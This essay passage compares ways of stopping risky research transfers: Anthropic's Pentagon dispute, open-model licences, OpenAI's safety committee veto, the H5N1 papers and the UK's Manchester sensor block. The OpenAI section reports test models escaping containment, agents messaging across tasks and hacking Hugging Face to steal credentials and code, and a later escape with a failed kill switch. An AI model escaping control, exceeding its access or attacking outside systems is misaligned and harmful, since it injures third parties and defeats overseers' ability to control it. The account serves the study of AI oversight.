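The F-35 comparison is a stronger argument against a power to approve individual missions than against limits agreed in advance, since any supplier can decide what it is willing to sell. Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by telephone came closer to what Zegart describes, but the alternative was to ban those uses without exception. The government's arguments are good reasons to end a contract, but they don't justify stopping the boot maker from using Claude for its payroll.

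Anthropic's position also has a weakness. If surveillance law is out of date, a limit on Claude protects Americans from only one company's models, while Congress could pass a law that covers every company's.

### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported safety provisions as "safety theater". In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose".

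This is better evidence of adverse selection than the GPT-2 or Mythos Preview cases. Anthropic insisted on limits and lost the work, and at least one rival accepted the clause Anthropic had refused. But some limits remained. OpenAI kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher who also wrote for the Stanford collection, says that OpenAI followed Anthropic in setting a limit on domestic surveillance because the public disliked the idea so much. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have improved OpenAI's terms. King adds that Palantir, which works mostly for governments, willingly provides the kind of data analysis that the big AI companies are reluctant to allow.

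The customer forced Anthropic out of the market, although Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude with two limits on its use. A rule binding every supplier to those limits would have protected Anthropic from being undercut, but the executive branch was demanding the opposite rule, so Congress would have had to impose the limits.

Even so, the exclusion was incomplete. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it. A supplier keeps some bargaining power at least while no rival can match its model.

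### Use limits on open models

Anthropic knew its customer was the Pentagon, but developers who publish a model's weights may never learn who is using it. They can still set similar limits through a licence. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), first proposed in 2018. Sahoo and colleagues would rely on licence conditions like these for code and models on public sites.

The original licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, is one example. It lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, but forbids uses such as exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The list does not mention weapons, but Meta's policy for its Llama models bars military use and espionage.

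Such terms are common. Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with licences of this kind by the end of 2023. The count does not measure how many users obeyed the terms.

Enforcement is difficult because the developer must discover the misuse, identify the user and sue in a court with jurisdiction. Stable Diffusion's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer cannot do this to a copy on an offline computer. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, which might not include someone who got the file from a friend.

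Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said its policy forbade military use, but it could not take the weights back. Within days, Meta announced that it would waive the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

These licences hinder honest users more than people determined to misuse a model. A hospital's lawyers might reject a model because of a clause on medical advice, even if doctors would check every answer. A fraudster already breaking the criminal law has little reason to worry about a licence. The clauses have most effect on companies with something to lose, which may comply because a former employee or a competitor could expose a breach.

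## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

A developer can do little to enforce a licence once a model's weights are public, but it has far more control before release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's managers want it to go ahead. Turner asked Google for a less powerful body but did not get one.

The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026 involved unreleased models.

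### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, led the committee, which would make recommendations to the full board.

Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The restraint was still voluntary, since OpenAI had granted the power and could take it back.

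That changed in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to raise money more easily. California had investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

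The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main terms. The committee stays in the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

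The clause about thresholds lets the committee use its own judgement. Without it, managers could argue that the committee could not block a model that had passed the company's tests. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. The committee oversees those decisions, and since 2025 it has had a documented right to demand more safeguards.

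The committee's veto also has outside backing from the attorneys general. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had campaigned against the original plan, explains that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly. OpenAI therefore can't abolish the veto as easily as it could in 2024.

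### What the committee can decide

Much of the committee's authority is unclear. Its powers must be consistent with practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI apparently described in an unpublished document from September 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements treat anything the committee's members do or decide as a safety and security issue. This is nearly circular and leaves open whether the committee can take up matters that managers regard as purely commercial.

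OpenAI's contract to sell the Pentagon access to a model is an example of a transfer, though the model may already have been released to the public. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee had reviewed the contract.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. The critics describe a contractual right of approval, which suggests that a release needs the committee's consent, while Delaware's summary describes a power to halt, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the contract. It could also explain how many members must agree to a halt and whether the nonprofit's full board can overrule them.

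OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The critics want the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the sale.

### Two formal requests for delay

For the committee's first two years, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ever used its power. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter declined to say, saying its proceedings were confidential.

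Kolter answered the question in court on 12 May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information or data before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

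These delays are the best evidence that the committee's veto exists in practice. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because the committee did not have to prove that a model was dangerous. It could delay a release just by saying that it hadn't seen enough, which also suggests that releases need its consent.

But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for things they can easily accept. There is no public example of the committee stopping a model that managers were determined to release. The two requests became public only because of an unrelated lawsuit, whereas Sahoo and colleagues would require their university committee to publish its decisions.

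### An attack by unreleased models

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, took part in the weekend-long attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

Not For Private Gain lists several chances OpenAI had to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, drawing largely on the company's own reports and staff presentations. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The company's system for monitoring models'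 reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had reported it publicly.

A veto over releases could not have stopped any of this, because the important decisions were about how to test the models and whether to continue after a warning. Staff made those decisions within days or hours. A committee of part-time directors is badly suited to making such decisions, even if it has the legal power to do so.

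It is uncertain whether the committee has that power. The Delaware terms let it oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it can ask about internal tests. It can also require "mitigation measures", and a pause in training might count as one. But the strongest measure the terms mention is halting a release, which suggests the negotiators were thinking mainly of finished models.

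The committee could avoid this problem by warning managers early that it would block the release of any model trained in unsafe conditions. A company that believed the warning would have little reason to pay for the training. The threat would not deter a company from training a research model it never meant to sell, and such a model can still escape.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee had heard before the attack, and the critics could not establish whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. By early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

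California has since sued both the company and the nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. A court may reject these allegations. By suing the nonprofit, which supervises the company, the state is trying to hold both responsible.

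### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work after the attack. It first paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

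Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold afterward. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and released Astra around the start of September. Сизов notes that the committee had the final say on that release, so it presumably either approved Astra or chose not to stop it.

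OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to "we" and does not mention the committee, but it does describe an emergency power for staff. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

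For a fast-moving incident, this rule has a better default than a release committee could offer, because people must stop work when they are in doubt. If it had applied in June, a team that wasn't sure what the agents were doing would have had to stop them. But the people who pause the work are employees, whose managers can order them to resume it.

OpenAI paused again within weeks, after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and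 another before release.

There is no public sign that the committee ordered either pause, though it may have pressed for them in private. On the available evidence, OpenAI paused voluntarily both times. In August, it reported that the pauses had led to high costs and research delays, and it estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

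OpenAI's rules gave the committee little help in judging when work could safely resume. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, the higher of its two danger thresholds, and OpenAI was supposed to specify them before any model got there. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not done so when it identified Astra as possibly Critical, so it had to work out the safeguards as it went along.

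OpenAI now has a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. It mainly covers models available to outsiders, along with some internal uses, and OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it. Most of the promises about training appear only in the older framework, which the company can change. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve its safety framework. Under the newer framework, managers present material updates to the committee "for oversight", which may or may not include a right to reject them.

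On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. If the committee had to approve those documents, its veto would extend to training. OpenAI currently describes them as guidelines it is still developing.

### Capture by the company

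A company can weaken a committee without defying it. The committee may have too few staff to check what it hears, or may never hear about a problem. Its members may also have good reasons to want the company to grow.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but as of September it had no chief executive. The company must give the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge, under an agreement OpenAI has not published.

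OpenAI sees the division of labour differently. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This makes some sense, since the company has the models, the computers and most of the experts, and a second laboratory would be wasteful. But a committee with no staff has to take the company's test results largely on trust, whereas nuclear inspectors, despite their limits, can take their own measurements.

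The committee also gets much of its information from managers. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors, but he won't learn about a problem this way if managers don't tell the directors about it.

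Staff can fail to report a danger without meaning to hide it. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May did not recognise the danger, so it had no obvious reason to report it. A right to see documents would not have helped the committee, which would have needed its own people who could read the raw test records and notice what the team had missed.

The two boards overlap almost completely. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the nonprofit board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. Unless the committee has lost members since 2025, three of its five belong to both boards and could outvote the other two. Those three normally have to weigh profit against the mission as company directors, but must ignore profit when serving on the committee. The attorneys general require annual training to help directors keep the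 two roles apart, but training seems unlikely to remove the conflict.

David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI can answer that Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain accepts that this meets a narrow definition of independence.

The nonprofit also has a large financial interest in the company. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which the critics fear could bias the committee towards speed. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. The nonprofit funds medical research, among other causes, so a committee member could sincerely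 believe that a delay would harm humanity.

Capture by outside investors looks less likely. Shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Kolter does not sit on that board, so shareholders cannot remove him this way.

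### A new member and a missing report

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the committee, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano helped develop a method for training models on human feedback at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later worked on AI standards for the US government. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

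OpenAI would probably not have chosen someone with Christiano's views if it had wanted a docile committee. But *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, timed to look good during an uproar over safety. Both assessments could be right, because the committee gained an expert willing to criticise OpenAI in public, but Christiano has only one vote.

In the same statement, Christiano urged outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. OpenAI has promised to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. These reports could show how often the committee intervenes and what resources it has. OpenAI had not published the first report by September, when it was nearly due, and there is no clear sign that it has done so since.

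### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

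The three wrote to the committee the following week. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they leaked to the press or went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, when, they say, OpenAI was still writing the rules for such work. Balesni was seeking an agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and discussed it with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked for the access to end, but later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

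Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company has a legitimate reason to keep some information private, since details of a security flaw could help the next attacker. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, but their account is specific enough for the committee to check.

The committee should care about the answer, because Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation it was supposed to oversee. The committee relies on people like them to notice problems that managers have missed or would prefer not to mention. Korbak and colleagues warn that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak and work as they did before. This could happen even if the dismissals were fair. Employees who don't know what they may share will tend to share less, and they may withhold evidence the committee needs.

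OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving safety staff a confidential way to reach the committee, and by letting the committee review the evidence before the company fires a member of that staff. The company could still fire someone who had leaked secrets, but it would first have to convince committee members who did not answer to the managers involved.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR, but that work has continued so far. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These organisations could give the committee some of the independent expertise it lacks, provided they can take their findings to it without asking managers first.

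## Bird-flu papers and a Manchester vision sensor: states stopping research transfers

OpenAI's safety committee depends on the company it oversees for staff and information. A government has its own experts and intelligence agencies, and it can fine or imprison people who defy it. In 2012, the Dutch government made a virologist get an export licence before sending a paper on bird flu to an American journal. In 2022, the British government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a company in Beijing. The commercial deal proved much easier to control than the publication.

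### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a flu virus that normally infects birds. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison altered the virus to test whether it could spread through the air between mammals. Both teams produced versions that passed between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. A few mutations were enough, according to *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies* (2013). The findings could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but could also help someone make one.

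That October, Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, reviewed the manuscripts. In December, the board recommended that the journals leave out key details and that only selected scientists see the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. This would have been a partial release, much like publishing a paper about an AI model without its weights.

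The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals held the papers back while the authors revised them. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that researchers working on H5N1 also stopped their experiments voluntarily and did not resume until January 2013. This restraint held better than the AI companies' has, probably because few laboratories could do the work and most relied on public funders rather than customers.

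The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. By then, members had seen new information from the authors, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). They still thought someone could misuse the papers, but said the new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation", as MDedge reported.

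Kawaoka believed that the board had come to see the work's public health value. The team had explained that viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread between ferrets, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. This made it more urgent to watch for those mutations, but it also left less work for anyone who wanted to create such a virus.

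The board thus reversed its position on the same experiments in roughly three months. If its December decision had been binding, the researchers would have needed a way to reopen it. In March, a third of the members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, so a rule that let a minority of that size block publication would have stopped it.

### The Dutch export licence

The matter remained unsettled in the Netherlands after the board changed its mind. According to a presentation published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export licence as its only tool. European law required a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the European Union, and *Science* is an American journal. No European government had previously demanded an export licence for a scientific manuscript.

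Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, "convinced we do not need one". A ministry spokesman said that the American board's view would "carry weight" but that the Dutch government would decide for itself (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). Publishing without a licence could have led to up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

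Neither the board nor the ministry got the methods removed. The board had more influence on the text, because the authors revised their papers to answer its concerns. It then asked Fouchier for more changes, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. There is no public sign that the ministry changed any of the text. Its demand may have delayed the paper by a few weeks, but the revisions took time too. The board's members could read a manuscript as scientists and ask for specific changes, whereas the ministry was applying a law designed mainly for trade.

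A refusal would not have achieved much by then. Fouchier had already announced the results at a meeting in Malta, *Science* had received the original manuscript the previous autumn, and Kawaoka's similar paper was about to appear. The Dutch government could not have kept the idea secret, but it could have kept one paper's full methods from general readers. That might have been worthwhile if those methods were unusually dangerous, as the six dissenting board members may have believed.

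### Two rulings and no answer

Erasmus Medical Center took the government to court over the principle. In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence, because publishing without one would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons (DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013)). Similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would need a licence too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

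The requirement covered applied research but not fundamental research, as Arms Control Law explains. This distinction is hard to apply to work like Fouchier's. How a virus comes to spread through the air is a basic question in biology, but the answer has obvious uses both in preparing for a pandemic and in causing one.

Erasmus appealed that November. In the summer of 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without saying who was right. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so there was no longer a live dispute, and the lower court should not have taken the case. (UNODA dates the decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.)

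More than three years after the government's demand, Dutch scientists still did not know whether they needed a licence for a paper like Fouchier's. The legal question could not be settled because Fouchier had complied. To get a ruling, a researcher would apparently have had to be refused a licence, or publish illegally and risk prison. An appeal system for a research veto should let people obey an order and still challenge it.

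### The American executive order

American officials focused on research funding rather than finished papers. On 29 March 2012, a day before the board announced its reversal, the US government told its agencies to regularly review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). On 5 May 2025, the day before a newer policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

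The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. In June 2025, NIH (2025) said it would end funding for such work in "countries of concern" and in other foreign countries without adequate oversight. It said it would also suspend other work covered by the order.

NIH suspended more than 40 awards that summer. At least 22 involved tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. A letter from Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, to the White House listed another 172 awards that the agency might suspend.

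Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged to be outside it. Memoli overruled them and told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH said in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* that the staff had "inappropriately" made this assessment and that Memoli's instruction brought the agency into line with the order.

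Some scientists suspected the government's motives went beyond safety. One told *Science* in 2026 that the policy that eventually followed seemed "intended to put a chill" on research, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter complaining that the suspended work was already under close scrutiny. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the 2026 policy as a step towards keeping a pledge of strong and transparent oversight, and said that dangerous gain-of-function research can endanger American lives (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

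People who wanted tighter limits were unhappy too. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to miss its deadline. Critics of gain-of-function research feared that the administration would never impose meaningful restrictions.

A senior official overruling specialists may be a sign of political capture, but it isn't proof. Memoli's list was meant to include every project that might be covered, and a short pause on doubtful projects is defensible if a review follows quickly. No review followed, because the policy that would have set one up was more than ten months late. The pause therefore went on longer, without anyone having to show that a particular tuberculosis project was dangerous.

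### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes in a biological agent, which include making the agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects and helping it resist treatment. The H5N1 experiments would probably have qualified, so NIH would have refused to fund them under this policy, and the papers might never have been written.

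Projects that only might produce such an outcome go to a single national review body. The body has about 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, to make a recommendation, and the funding agency then decides. But the agency can't fund the project until the review is finished, so a slow review stops the work as effectively as a refusal. The policy provides no appeal.

Scientists must immediately halt a project that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation.

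The policy suggests that journals consider stricter reviews, but it does not ban publication. A project's safety plan can also require its scientists to inform a publisher before submitting a manuscript.

The policy is much less strict about AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. A federally funded team could therefore release a model capable of designing a dangerous virus without violating the policy. The policy would stop the team from making the virus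 with federal money, but it would not bind a privately funded laboratory that downloaded the model.

Scientists disagreed about how strict the policy would be in practice. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026) objected that the policy's broad categories could shut down research needed to respond to future outbreaks.

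Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the national review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. A grant suspended in July 2025 could therefore stay on hold for well over a year.

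### The Manchester sensor

The Manchester case involved hardware related to the camera-navigation software that Righetti and Boulanin worried about. The university's SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 sensors output an analysis of a scene instead of ordinary images, according to the Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *UK Blocks Chinese Company From Acquiring Knowledge On Vision Sensing Technology*. They are fast and use little power, so they suit small robots and drones. The university suggested using them in robotics, virtual reality, cars, toys and surveillance (Slaughter and May's *Two deals by Chinese companies blocked*).

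The researchers had been open about military uses, writing in a funding proposal that agile drones and vision-based navigation would have civilian and military applications in reconnaissance and search and rescue (quoted in Alston & Bird, *Sending a signal*, 2022). The university told the *Financial Times* that it had voluntarily referred the licence to the government.

The licence would have allowed Beijing Infinite Vision Technology to develop, manufacture, use and sell products based on the sensors. On 20 July 2022, the business secretary blocked the licence under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. This was the first deal the government had blocked under the Act, according to DWF's *National security concerns lead to UK's first NSI Act acquisition block* (2022).

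The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) briefly explains that the technology had dual-use applications and could be used to build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten national security. The risk would arise when the company acquired the intellectual property. The minister considered the order necessary and proportionate.

The government's public case is thin. The notice does not identify a weapon or a military customer, and it includes nothing about the company's record. The government may have had intelligence that it couldn't publish, or may have been worried about Chinese buyers of such technology in general. Sahoo and colleagues would require their university committee to find a credible and documented risk, and the notice alone would not meet that standard.

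Six months later, the minister changed the order. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees, since the first version had apparently left some doubt about what staff could do with their own invention. It also let the university share the technology in some circumstances, with the minister's agreement, but the licence remained blocked.

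### How the British law works

The Act covers acquisitions of companies and of assets, including designs, software and other intellectual property. Buyers must notify the government before acquiring certain stakes in companies working in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Notification is voluntary for assets, so a university that licenses its research does not normally have to report the deal. It may still want to, because the government cannot later intervene in a deal it has cleared unless it was misled.

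Once officials accept a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. It can call in any deal covered by the Act if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security, whether or not anyone has notified it. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025) limits the assessment to 30 working days, which the government can extend by another 45. Further extensions need the buyer's agreement. Time the parties spend answering formal requests for information does not count towards the limit.

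At the end of the review, the government either clears the deal or issues a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or make the buyer undo it. An order must meet a higher standard than a call-in. The minister must conclude that a risk to national security is more likely than not to arise, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the harm itself need only be possible, as in the Manchester notice.

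Anyone can challenge the order by asking a court for judicial review, normally within 28 days. The court checks whether the minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but does not decide for itself whether the technology is dangerous. In 2024, the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment company LetterOne, which the government had ordered to sell a broadband business. The parties can also ask the minister to change or revoke an order, and the government must keep every order under review.

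The government allows most deals to go ahead. In the year to March 2026, it received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. It issued nine final orders, of which eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The blocked deal was a Chinese investment in automotive and battery technology, and the government has since blocked another (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

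AI accounted for 7% of the deals the government called in, down from 21% the year before, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). That is a fall from about 12 deals to about four. None of the nine final orders fell into the AI category. The government plans to limit the category mainly to companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out most of those that only use them (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, *It’s that time of the year again*, 2026).

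None of the final orders involved university research either, but two of the four deals that the parties withdrew after a call-in did, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The parties may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, or for unrelated commercial reasons. The government must publish notice of a final order but not of earlier steps, so outsiders can't tell how much research the government stops without a formal block.

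The process can also take much longer than the 30 to 60 days that Sahoo and colleagues expect their veto to add. For called-in deals that ended in a final order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days, nearly six months. A start-up that needs the licence income might run out of money before then.

Manchester lost its deal after reporting it, so another university might decide not to report its own. That would be risky, because last year the government called in six deals it had found for itself, and it issued final orders on three of them. Before signing anything, universities can also get advice from the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, which has run its service since 2022 (UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026)).

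### Stopping a paper and stopping a deal

The four systems differ most in what happens when nobody makes a decision.

| | US biosecurity board, 2011–12 | Dutch export licence, 2012 | US funding policy, 2026 | UK Act, applied to a research licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The board only advises | Government | Funding agency, after a national review | Minister |
| What they can stop | Nothing directly | Sending a paper abroad | Federal funding for experiments | A deal with a particular buyer |
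| If nobody decides | The paper can appear | The paper can't legally leave | The project gets no money | The deal can go ahead |
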